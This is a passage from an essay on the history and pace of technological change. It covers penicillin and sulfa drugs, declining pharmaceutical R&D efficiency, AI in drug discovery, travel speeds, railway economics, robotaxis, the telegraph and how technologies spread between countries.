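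Another reason to doubt the high figure is that Cutler and Miller themselves attribute only about 5 of the 41 percentage points to waterborne diseases. Another 20 points come from pneumonia, tuberculosis, meningitis and diphtheria, which people don't normally catch from drinking water. Frequent typhoid or diarrhoea may have left people too weak to survive other infections, or cities may have bought filters at about the time they were becoming healthier for other reasons.

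Anderson, Charles and Rees's own larger study, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (2022), covered 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. It found that filtration cut infant mortality by 11 to 12%, almost exactly Cutler and Miller's corrected figure. It found no clear benefit, on average, from chlorination, sewage treatment or stricter milk standards. However, NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* describes related work in which chlorination reduced infant deaths by 9% among Black families but had no visible effect among white ones.

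The same researchers studied the American campaign against tuberculosis, using data on deaths in more than 500 towns and cities from 1900 to 1917. Opening a state sanatorium, which isolated patients, lowered deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs by almost 4%. Bans on spitting and on shared drinking cups had little effect. Yet the national death rate from tuberculosis fell from 194 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 71 in 1930. In the NBER article, Anderson and colleagues conclude that the campaign contributed little to this fall. They allow that nutrition and income may explain the wider decline in mortality, a view close to McKeown's original one.

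Water filtration clearly saved many infants and nearly eliminated typhoid in some cities. The evidence that public works caused most of the decline in mortality is much weaker, and no other single explanation has better support.

### The first drugs that changed national death rates

Sulfa drugs are easier to study because they arrived suddenly and worked on some diseases but not others. In *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, the economists Seema Jayachandran, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Kimberly Smith compared American death rates from diseases the drugs could treat with those from diseases they could not. Better hospitals or diets should have reduced deaths from both groups of diseases.

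Between 1937 and 1943, sulfa drugs cut maternal deaths in the United States by 24 to 36%, pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32% and scarlet fever deaths by 52 to 65%. They cut total mortality by only 2 to 3%, because most people died of other causes, and raised life expectancy by 0.4 to 0.7 years. That was a large gain for one group of drugs in six years, but small compared with the 20 years that England and Wales had gained since the 1850s. White Americans benefited more than Black Americans, who had less access to doctors.

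Sulfa drugs lowered death rates almost at once because doctors could prescribe them without rebuilding hospitals and several companies could already make them. Electric motors, by contrast, took about 40 years to raise productivity.

### Penicillin, from a spoiled dish to mass production

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, found that mould had contaminated a dish of bacteria and that the bacteria near it were dissolving. He named the active substance penicillin and published his results in 1929. The mould made very little of it, and it broke down easily. Fleming's assistants and then biochemists under Harold Raistrick tried to purify it, but lost most of its activity in the process. Fleming never gave it to an infected animal, an experiment that might have persuaded others to keep working on it.

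Ten years passed before Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem at Oxford. Their colleague Norman Heatley found a way to keep the penicillin intact. It moves from cold, slightly acidic water into a solvent, leaving many impurities behind, and moves back into clean water when the acidity falls. The team could then freeze-dry the solution to a powder. On 25 May 1940 they injected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning only the four treated mice were still alive.

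The team next had to make enough penicillin to treat a person, who weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse. The mould grew only on the surface of a shallow liquid, so they grew it in hospital bedpans and then in hundreds of specially made pots. In February 1941 they treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved for several days while the researchers recovered penicillin from his urine to use again. Then the supply ran out, and he died in March.

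British drug companies were busy with the war, so Florey and Heatley flew to the United States in July 1941. At a government farming laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, they and Andrew Moyer fed the mould with corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch making, which raised the yield more than tenfold. Supplies were still so small that in March 1942 one American patient used up about half of the country's penicillin.

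Companies needed to grow the mould throughout a deep tank instead of on the surface of liquid in a pot. Fleming's strain did poorly when submerged, so the Peoria laboratory collected moulds from many places and found a much better one on a rotting cantaloupe in 1943. Other researchers improved it with X-rays. Engineers also had to pump sterile air through thousands of litres of liquid without letting in other microbes, which could ruin a whole batch. Pfizer, which already made citric acid by fermentation, opened a large deep-tank plant in Brooklyn in March 1944. American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to about 6.8 trillion in 1945, doubling roughly every three months.

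Penicillin took about 16 years to go from Fleming's discovery to mass production, but the last stage, from the mouse experiments to the Brooklyn plant, took under four. BASF needed about as long to turn Haber's ammonia apparatus into a factory. The war helped because governments paid for the work and made competing companies share results. Most of the earlier delay came from a lack of money and interest. Freeze-drying and solvents already existed in the early 1930s, so a determined team could probably have started several years sooner.

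### Fewer new drugs for each dollar

Streptomycin and many other antibiotics followed within about fifteen years, along with the first drugs for high blood pressure and severe mental illness. Research spending then rose much faster than the number of new drugs. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years after 1950, a figure quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. The paper calls this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

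Munos (2009) analysed about 1,200 new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, had approved since 1950, and found that companies' output of new drugs had been roughly constant. If output is constant and drugs per dollar halve every nine years, spending must double every nine years, or grow about 8% a year after inflation.

Scannell and colleagues propose several causes. One is that a new drug has to improve on old ones, which are often good and, once their patents expire, cheap. A new ulcer drug, for example, has to compete with tablets that cost pennies. This explanation is convincing for ulcers or high blood pressure, but much less so for Alzheimer's disease, where companies spent heavily for decades with few good drugs to compete against.

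Stricter regulation is another explanation for the slowdown. In 1937 an American company sold sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous liquid, killing more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects around the world, a 1962 law also required proof that drugs worked. Each rule made trials longer or larger, but regulation can't fully explain the slowdown. Many drugs fail because they don't help patients, and looser rules would only have let those drugs onto the market. Another cause the paper gives is that companies added staff and projects when money was plentiful.

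One explanation for the slowdown is the way companies search for drugs. From the 1980s they increasingly picked a single protein that seemed to cause a disease and used robots to test huge numbers of molecules against it. The tests became far cheaper, but the cost of each successful drug kept rising. A molecule can act on its protein as intended and still not help the patient if the protein matters less than researchers thought. Domagk's tests in mice were slow, but they could detect a drug that test-tube experiments would have missed.

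Scannell and Jim Bosley quantified this idea in a 2016 paper. They modelled how well a laboratory test predicts a drug's effect in people, using a correlation that runs from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. Raising the correlation by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. The model is simplified, but it explains how a company could test molecules far faster and still find no more drugs.

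The number of new drugs has since risen, from about 24 FDA approvals a year in the 2000s to about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. Scannell and other researchers reported in 2020 that the decline in drugs per dollar had stopped around 2010 and had partly reversed. They attributed this partly to human genetics, which helps companies choose proteins that actually affect a disease. However, many of the recent drugs treat rare diseases or particular cancers, for which trials can be small and prices high. Approval counts also give a drug for a few hundred people the same weight as semaglutide, the diabetes and obesity drug that millions now take.

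### What AI has shortened, and what it has not

By late 2026 AI had shortened some of the work before a drug reaches patients. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, can often predict a protein's shape in minutes, while finding it by experiment could take months or years. AI also helps chemists choose which molecules to make. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, says its programmes from 2021 to 2024 took about 13 months on average to find a molecule ready for safety testing, compared with the more usual two and a half to four years. The company chose both the programmes and the comparison, so the typical saving may be smaller.

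Clinical trials have not sped up in the same way. AI can help to find suitable patients and draft documents, but researchers still have to give people the drug and wait. Insilico's best-known drug, rentosertib, is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs. The company took about 18 months to get from choosing a protein to target to choosing the molecule. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients then took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but a trial that small cannot show whether patients live longer, and larger trials take years.

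Covid-19 vaccines show how much the waiting time can vary. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Testing went unusually fast because governments paid for factories in advance and infections were so common that 196 cases appeared among 30,000 volunteers within months. A drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease cannot be tested as quickly, because patients decline gradually over years.

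Faster discovery alone can shorten drug development only so much. As a rough example, suppose a drug takes five years to reach its first trial, six years in trials and one year in review. Halving the time before the first trial shortens the total from 12 years to nine and a half. Even if discovery took no time at all, the drug would still need seven years. This is a serious problem for predictions that AI will compress decades of biology into a few years.

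AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, so raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would halve the number of drugs a company has to test for each approval. A 2024 study led by researchers at the Boston Consulting Group found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, a better rate than is usual for the industry. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. Scannell, in an essay for the OECD that drew on work published up to 2021, expected AI's effect on drug discovery to be modest in the near term. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the ten drugs tested in the second phase are too few to tell whether it has become better at predicting what will work in people.

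## Travel: two centuries of rising speed, then a plateau

In 1754 the stagecoach from Edinburgh to London took ten days in summer and twelve in winter, according to an advertisement in *18th century road and coach improvements* (Jane Austen's World, 2008). A train now covers the same 400 miles in a little over four hours. Crossing the Atlantic took weeks in 1754 and about eight hours in 1960, and it still takes about eight hours today. The table gives approximate times for the fastest regular services.

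| Date | London–Edinburgh | Britain to New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1750s | 10 days by coach | 6 to 8 weeks by sail |
| 1830s | 40 to 48 hours by coach | 5 weeks by sail, or 15 days by steamship from 1838 |
| 1860s | 10½ hours by train | 9 or 10 days by steamship |
| About 1900 | 8¼ hours by train | 6 days by steamship |
| Late 1930s | 6 hours by train | 4 to 5 days by steamship |
| About 1960 | 6 to 7 hours by train | 8 hours by jet |
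| 2026 | A little over 4 hours by train, or 1¼ hours in the air | 8 hours by jet |

### Faster coaches before steam

Between the 1750s and the 1830s, the coach journey from Edinburgh to London became five or six times as fast. By the 1860s, the railway had made the trip only about four times as fast again. Shorter coach routes improved similarly. Cambridge to London took about two days in 1750 and under seven hours by 1820, according to Historic UK's *The Stagecoach*. Coaches saved part of this time by running through the night and changing horses more often, so their speed on the road rose less than the journey times suggest.

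Better roads made much of the difference. Turnpike trusts, local bodies that charged tolls and spent the money on main roads, became effective after about 1750. *Fixing the roads*, by Dan Bogart and two colleagues for the University of Cambridge, uses travellers' diaries to show that they were 78% more likely to find a road at least acceptable in 1760–1820 than in the century before. Breeders also supplied better horses, and coachbuilders fitted steel springs. By 1835 these changes had cut London coach fares to about 27% of what they would otherwise have been.

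Even so, only fairly wealthy people could afford to travel this way, and a team of horses could not pull a coach much faster than 12 miles an hour for long. Sailing ships improved less. From 1818, some left Liverpool and New York on fixed dates, which saved passengers days of waiting in port, but the crossing still depended on the wind.

### What held each kind of transport back

The first locomotives were too heavy for their track. In 1804 Richard Trevithick ran one at a Welsh ironworks, where it broke the brittle cast-iron rails. In 1820 John Birkinshaw patented a way to roll long rails from wrought iron, which is much less likely to snap, and by 1829 Robert Stephenson's Rocket could reach about 30 miles an hour. Railways later used the telegraph to keep trains safely apart. Trains sometimes ran slower than their engines allowed. In 1888 rival companies raced each other from London to Edinburgh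 in under seven and a half hours, then agreed on a longer minimum journey time that lasted until 1932.

Steamships had to carry their own coal, and going faster used far more of it. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so going 20% faster takes about 1.73 times the power and, because the voyage is shorter, about 1.44 times the coal. Early steamers could cross the Atlantic, but on the way to China they had to stop often for coal, and the coal they carried left little room for cargo. Sailing ships kept most of the long-distance trade until 1866, when Alfred Holt's steamships began using compound engines. These engines used the same steam twice, and the ships could sail 8,500 miles without refuelling.

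Cars needed smooth roads and petrol, and both were scarce for early motorists. Britain also limited powered vehicles to 4 miles an hour on country roads until 1896 and did not open its first long motorway until 1959. Driving from London to Edinburgh still takes seven or eight hours, about as long as the fastest trains took in 1888. The car's main advantage, which journey times do not show, was that people could leave when they liked and go where no train went.

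Aircraft speeds rose quickly until the 1940s, when propellers reached a limit because their blades lose efficiency as the tips approach the speed of sound. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany had both run jet engines by 1937, but early jets used a lot of fuel. The first jet airliner, the Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 because of metal fatigue, and regular jet flights across the Atlantic began only in 1958. By then many cities had long concrete runways, often built for wartime bombers. Airlines of the 1930s had used flying boats partly because such runways were rare.

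The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at 550 to 600 miles an hour, and the Boeing 787 now cruises at about 560. Airliners improved in other ways. In *Fuel Efficiency Trends for New Commercial Jet Aircraft* (2015), Anastasia Kharina and Daniel Rutherford estimated that new airliners' average fuel use fell about 45% between 1968 and 2014. Flying also became much safer and cheaper, so many more people could travel at 1960 speeds.

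### How much the railways added to the economy

The economist Robert Fogel made the best-known estimate of what railways were worth to the United States. In a 1964 book he calculated how much more it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by river, canal and wagon. He called the difference the social saving. In its simplest form:

social saving = (cost per ton without railways − cost per ton with railways) × tons moved in 1890

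Fogel allowed for farmers abandoning land too far from water, and he planned extra canals that Americans could have built. He estimated the loss at about 2.7% of national output, less than a year's growth at the time. He thought his method, if anything, overstated the loss, since people would have shipped fewer goods at the higher price.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, used land values instead. They found the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used these to calculate each county's market access:

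market access of a county = sum over other counties of (population × transport cost^−θ)

Here transport cost is a multiple of the price of the goods, and θ measures how strongly trade falls as the cost rises. If θ is 3 and a railway cuts the cost of reaching a city from 1.5 to 1.25, that city's contribution to market access grows by a factor of (1.5 ÷ 1.25)³, or about 1.73. The method can therefore detect the effect of a new line hundreds of miles away, which a comparison of counties with and without railways would miss.

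Farmland became more valuable where market access rose. Workers can move to where wages are highest but land cannot, so in this model landowners receive the gains. Removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by 60%. Farmland earned only a small part of national income, so the yearly loss would have been 3.2% of output, close to Fogel's figure.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, obtained a much larger estimate by dropping an assumption behind both earlier ones. Fogel, like Donaldson and Hornbeck, had assumed that businesses everywhere expand until another dollar spent on labour, materials and capital adds exactly a dollar of output. In the manufacturing census, however, firms spent only about 80 cents on these inputs for each dollar of sales. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take this gap as evidence that factories were too small, perhaps because owners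 could not borrow or faced little competition. If another 80 cents of inputs produces another dollar of goods, the economy gains 20 cents that do not appear in freight costs or land values.

| Estimate | What it counts | Yearly loss without railways, as a share of 1890 output |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Higher transport costs | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Lower farmland values | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Lost output minus the cost of inputs saved | 5.5% |
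| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, population a third lower | The same | 14% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, population two-thirds lower | The same | 26.7% |

Population matters so much because the United States grew through immigration. The largest estimate assumes that, without railways, people would have left or stayed away until real wages were as high as they actually were in 1890. Inputs would then have been about 67% lower, a fall of 1.11 in natural logarithms. Total sales were 1.6 times national output, so multiplying 1.11 by the average gap of 0.132 and then by 1.6 gives a fall of 0.234 on the same scale, or about 21%. The rest of the 26.7% loss comes from production moving to counties where the gaps were smaller.

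The result depends heavily on whether those gaps are real. Without them the extra loss would be zero, and if they existed only in manufacturing the largest estimate would fall to 16.5%. Old census returns may also have missed some of the firms' costs. Still, Hornbeck and Rotemberg make a good case that Fogel's figure is not an upper limit.

The estimate that holds population fixed, 5.5%, is more useful for judging the pace of technical change, because the largest estimate, 26.7%, mostly reflects how many people lived in the country. Adding the 5.5% to Fogel's 2.7% gives about 8%, or roughly 0.14 percentage points of growth a year over the 60 years from 1830. Even the 26.7% comes to only about half a point a year.

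### Concorde and the limits on speed

Concorde, which Britain and France built together, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 at twice the speed of sound. It flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours. Faster airliners were therefore physically possible, but drag made them expensive to fly. At cruising speed, Concorde's wings produced about 7 units of lift for each unit of drag, against about 17 for a Boeing 747. Concorde carried about 100 people and used roughly as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a 747 carrying four times as many.

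A supersonic aircraft makes a loud boom along its whole path, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land. The ban ruled out many routes, including New York to Los Angeles. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes in the 1960s, but only the British and French national airlines flew it in regular service, with 14 aircraft between them.

Supersonic flight over the ocean remained legal, and many rich travellers crossed the Atlantic. If the sonic boom had been the only problem, other airlines should have wanted Concorde for that route. They didn't, which suggests that cost limited its use more than the boom did, although a larger legal market could have spread the development cost over more aircraft. In June 2025 President Trump ordered American regulators to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land, which would open new routes but not reduce the drag.

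Each doubling of speed also saves less time than the last. The steamship saved about 20 days on the Atlantic crossing in 1838, the jet about four days compared with the liners of the 1950s, and Concorde four or five hours compared with other jets. Concorde passengers still had to get to the airport and wait there, so their whole trip took more than half as long as it did on an ordinary jet.

### Forecasts of faster travel

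Crossing the Atlantic took about 840 hours by sail in 1830 and 8 hours by jet in 1958, so the time halved about every 19 years. A forecaster in 1960 could reasonably have extended that trend to predict a crossing of 4 hours by 1977 and about 40 minutes by 2026. Concorde slightly beat the first prediction when it began flying between London and New York in November 1977, and the trend failed only after that.

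Aircraft makers expected speeds to keep rising too. Boeing put the 747's cockpit above the main deck so that the aircraft could load cargo through its nose, partly because it expected supersonic airliners to take over passenger travel. In the late 1960s, American officials forecast sales of about 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990. Congress stopped funding their development in 1971, before a prototype was complete.

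Forecasts of space travel failed in a similar way. For the RAND Corporation's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked a panel of experts when various events would happen. The median answers put a Moon landing around 1969, a permanent Moon base in the early 1980s and a landing on Mars in the mid-1980s. The Moon landing happened in 1969, but nobody has landed there since 1972, and nobody has gone to Mars. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed both interplanetary travel and home computers among a hundred developments they thought very likely by the end of the century.

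These forecasters understood engineering, but went wrong mostly by assuming that governments would keep paying. NASA received over 4% of American federal spending in 1966, when beating the Soviet Union to the Moon was a national goal, and about 1% by 1975. Costs also rise steeply with speed. A rocket's mass at launch, divided by its mass when the fuel is gone, must equal e^(v/u), where v is the total change of speed it needs and u is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit takes a change of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and drag. With a good exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres a second, the ratio is about 8, and doubling the change of speed raises it to about 65.

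As with lamps, the long rise in travel speed depended on new machines replacing those that had reached their limits. Nobody had a successor to the jet that enough people would pay for.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars do not make journeys much faster, but they free the driver's time and could make taxis cheaper. They have worked in demonstrations for decades. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Germany got a van to drive itself on an empty motorway at about 60 miles an hour. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles, while they worked the accelerator and brake. In a desert race held by the American government in 2004, no vehicle got further than 7.4 miles along the 142-mile course, but a year later five vehicles finished a similar one.

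Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the taxi firm Lyft, predicted that they would provide most of its rides within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. But Google's former project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Tesla was still far from Musk's figure in November 2026, when the Texas vehicle register listed 1,507 driverless Teslas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), and not all of them were necessarily carrying passengers.

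The demonstrations misled people because driving safely depends on rare events. A person had to steer the 1995 minivan for only about 50 miles, but human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have an injury crash only about once every 265,000 miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Like clinical trials, such testing takes a long time, and better software alone cannot remove the wait.

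Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The difference is too large to dismiss easily, but the data come from five mostly warm American cities and do not show how the cars would perform on icy roads.

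Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*) to over 400,000 by February 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), doubling about every seven months. At that rate they would have reached almost 900,000 a week by October, but the company was then giving a figure of more than 500,000 (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*). Growth had probably slowed, unless the published figure was well out of date.

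By late 2026 Waymo operated in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its cars drove about 50 million miles a quarter, but Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share was roughly one mile in 16,000. It was also expensive to run. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, though the division includes other businesses.

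Other companies' figures are harder to compare. The Chinese company Baidu (2026) reports that its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and had reached 30 cities by October. Its total counts "autonomous" kilometres, which may include some with a safety driver. In December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear how many of them had a human supervisor.

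The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that China could have a million robotaxis by 2035. Forecasts of driverless cars in the 2010s missed their dates, which is a reason to doubt the timing of this one, but people were also wrong to conclude from those misses that driverless taxis would never work.

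## Communication: from the telegraph to the internet

The electric telegraph let ordinary news travel faster than a horse or ship for the first time. France had relayed government messages by semaphore tower since the 1790s, but the towers needed daylight and clear weather. Inventors in Britain and the United States had working electric systems by the late 1830s, and in 1851 a cable under the Channel connected Dover to Calais. A message to America still had to go by mail, according to *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cables 1865-1866*, a history from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology.

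Mail steamers took one to two weeks to cross the Atlantic. Some dropped barrels of news off Cape Race in Newfoundland, where a boat picked them up so the news could be sent on by telegraph. *Cabot Strait Cable and 1857-58 Atlantic Cables* reports that the drops continued until the cable of 1866.

### The Atlantic cable

The first Atlantic cable snapped five times in 1857 and 1858 before two ships finished laying it on 5 August 1858, according to *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*. Crowds celebrated on both sides of the ocean. But Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, or about ten minutes a word, according to Megger's *Telegraphy spans the Atlantic*. The cable carried messages for only about three weeks, and the IET dates its final failure to 20 October.

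A long undersea cable stores electric charge, so a sharp pulse at one end comes out blurred at the other. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had calculated that the blurring grows with the square of the length, so it is 100 times worse in a cable ten times as long. He favoured a thick copper core and a very sensitive receiver. Wildman Whitehouse, the company's electrician, instead used high voltages, which further damaged a cable that already had manufacturing faults and might have failed soon anyway.

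Another cable broke in 1865. The successful one opened on 28 July 1866. It had nearly three times as much copper per mile as the first and could carry up to eight words a minute. At first a 20-word message cost £20, several months' pay for a labourer, so the main users were governments, newspapers and merchants.

### What faster news did to the cotton trade

In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) used the transatlantic telegraph cable to measure the value of faster news. Merchants bought American cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to British mills, so they had to guess its price on arrival. Steinwender used newspapers to collect daily prices for the same grade of cotton in both cities, along with shipments, freight charges and the age of the latest foreign news. Her data cover 604 working days, from a year before the cable to a year after it.

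On 30 September 1865, demand for cotton rose in Liverpool, and the price went up 12% within two days. The steamer that reached New York on 2 October was still carrying prices from 23 September. New York's price jumped and merchants shipped more cotton only after the news arrived on 9 October.

| Daily average | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of news from Liverpool in New York | 10.0 working days | 1.3 working days |
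| Liverpool price minus New York price, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Cotton shipped from New York to Liverpool, bales | 460 | 632 |

The average price gap fell 35%, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell 93%. Shipments rose 37% and became more variable, because merchants could now respond to changes in demand.

A before-and-after comparison is risky because the American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin. Steinwender therefore also used delays within each year, which occurred when bad weather slowed the steamers or the cable broke down. Each extra day of delay was associated with roughly 15% more variance in the price gap, though this estimate is imprecise. Her best evidence is that, before the cable, New York prices followed the latest Liverpool price merchants had received and did not respond to newer prices still on their way by ship.

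The price of cotton in New York fell by about a quarter over the two years, so the average gap fell only from 16% to 14% of that price. Steinwender prefers to measure the gap in pence because most shipping costs depended on weight. The fall in variance is more convincing than the fall in the average gap because it is large on either measure.

She estimates the cable's benefit at 8% of the yearly value of American cotton exports. Cotton made up over half of American exports, and if exports were about 6% of national output, the gain was roughly a quarter of 1% of output. That is much less than Fogel's 2.7% for the railways, but it covers only one commodity.

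### From the telephone to the internet

Households adopted later communication devices at very different speeds. The table gives approximate dates for the United States. Mobile phone figures are subscriptions per 100 people, and the rest are shares of households.

| Device | Invention | First public service | Reached 10% | Reached 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 1878 | 1903 | 1946 |
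| Radio | 1895 | 1920 | 1925 | 1931 |
| Television | 1927 | 1941 | 1950 | 1954 |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 1983 | 1994 | 2002 |
| Internet | 1983 | 1990 | 1996 | 2001 |

The telephone spread slowly, partly because it was expensive. In the early 1890s, a business in New York could pay $240 a year for one, about half of what a factory worker earned. Prices fell after Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, when thousands of rival companies started up and farmers strung their own lines. By 1929, 42% of households had a telephone.

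Many families gave up their telephones during the Depression. The share of households with one fell to 31% in 1933 and did not pass its 1929 level until the early 1940s. On farms the decline had started earlier, with the share falling from 39% in 1920 to 25% in 1940. Some farmers could now get the news by radio and drive to town, and the cheap telephone lines they had built were wearing out.

Radio kept spreading through the Depression, from about 40% of households in 1930 to 83% in 1940. A family with a radio could listen for little more than the cost of the power, whereas telephone subscribers had to pay a bill every month. The S-curve is therefore a poor guide to the adoption of a service that people can easily cancel.

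### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Most countries kept no record of when their first telephone or lorry arrived. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, worked out these dates from later figures on how much each country used each technology. They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after invention on average.

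Their method relies on the fact that use grows fastest just after a technology arrives. In simplified form:

log of use = a + b × year + c × log(years since arrival) + an adjustment for income

Here a differs from country to country, while b and c are the same everywhere for a given technology. The part of the curve that depends on arrival rises at a rate proportional to 1 ÷ (years since arrival), so it rises four times as fast in a country that got the technology 10 years ago as in one that got it 40 years ago. Comin and Hobijn find the arrival date that best fits each country's curve, then subtract the invention date from it to get the adoption lag.

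For example, an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), counts from an American steamboat patent of 1788 and puts the arrival of steamships and motor ships at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. But Japan had steamships in the 1850s, so these dates don't always show when people first used a technology. The draft also leaves out nearly a third of the cases because the method gave implausible dates for them, including some more than ten years before the invention.

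According to the draft, the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by a country fell by 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began well before the internet. It must end eventually, because the lag cannot fall below zero.

### How much countries use what they adopt

A country can get its first telephones early and still have very few of them decades later. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured both how late technologies arrived and how intensively they were used, covering 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a chart of a technology's use over time, a longer adoption lag moves a country's curve to the right, while less intensive use moves it down. They adjusted for income, so the differences in intensity do not simply reflect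 poorer countries buying less of everything.

The average lag was 42 years, and poorer countries' lags had moved closer to those of rich ones. Intensity of use had moved the other way. Non-Western countries used technologies 47% as intensively as Western ones on average, and the gap was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. (Their Western group includes Japan.)

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technologies spread account for about 75% of the increase in this gap. The most important difference in the nineteenth century was that technologies reached non-Western countries later, while in the twentieth it was that those countries used them less intensively. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use differed, and their measure of it could reflect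 anything from bad roads to laws that protect older industries.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, seems to point the other way. It finds that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4% a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Both findings can be true if poor countries catch up quickly at first with a new technology but level off further below rich countries than they did with older ones.

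### Is adoption getting faster?

Radio and the internet each took about 13 years to reach 50 million users, if radio is counted from the first regular broadcasts in 1920 and the internet from 1983, when its networks adopted common technical rules. A widely repeated list instead gives 38 years for radio, 13 for television and four for the internet. The figure for radio only makes sense if the count starts with Guglielmo Marconi's experiments in the mid-1890s, while the internet's starts in the early 1990s, when the public began to use the web. The world's population was also much larger by the 1990s, so 50 million users were a smaller share of it.

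The next table uses the American dates given earlier and changes only the starting point.

| Years to reach 50% | From invention | From first public service | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 70 | 68 | 43 |
| Radio | 36 | 11 | 6 |
| Television | 27 | 13 | 4 |
| Mobile phone | 29 | 19 | 8 |
| Internet | 18 | 11 | 5 |

Adoption seems to speed up when measured from each device's invention, with the mobile phone as a small exception. But the internet spread only as fast as radio when measured from the first public service, and television was the fastest to go from 10% to 50% of households. These figures give little support to the idea that household adoption has kept accelerating since the 1920s, although five devices in one country are a small sample.

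The internet looks even slower when the threshold is 90% of American households. Television reached that level in 1962, 21 years after commercial broadcasting began, even though the Second World War had stopped the production of sets for several years. Home internet took about 31 years, until around 2021. Many of the last households to go online were old, poor or rural, and some did not want it.

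The cross-country evidence for faster adoption is stronger but has a similar weakness. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended Comin and Mestieri's work to 31 technologies. The table shows some of the paper's average lags.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
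| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 |

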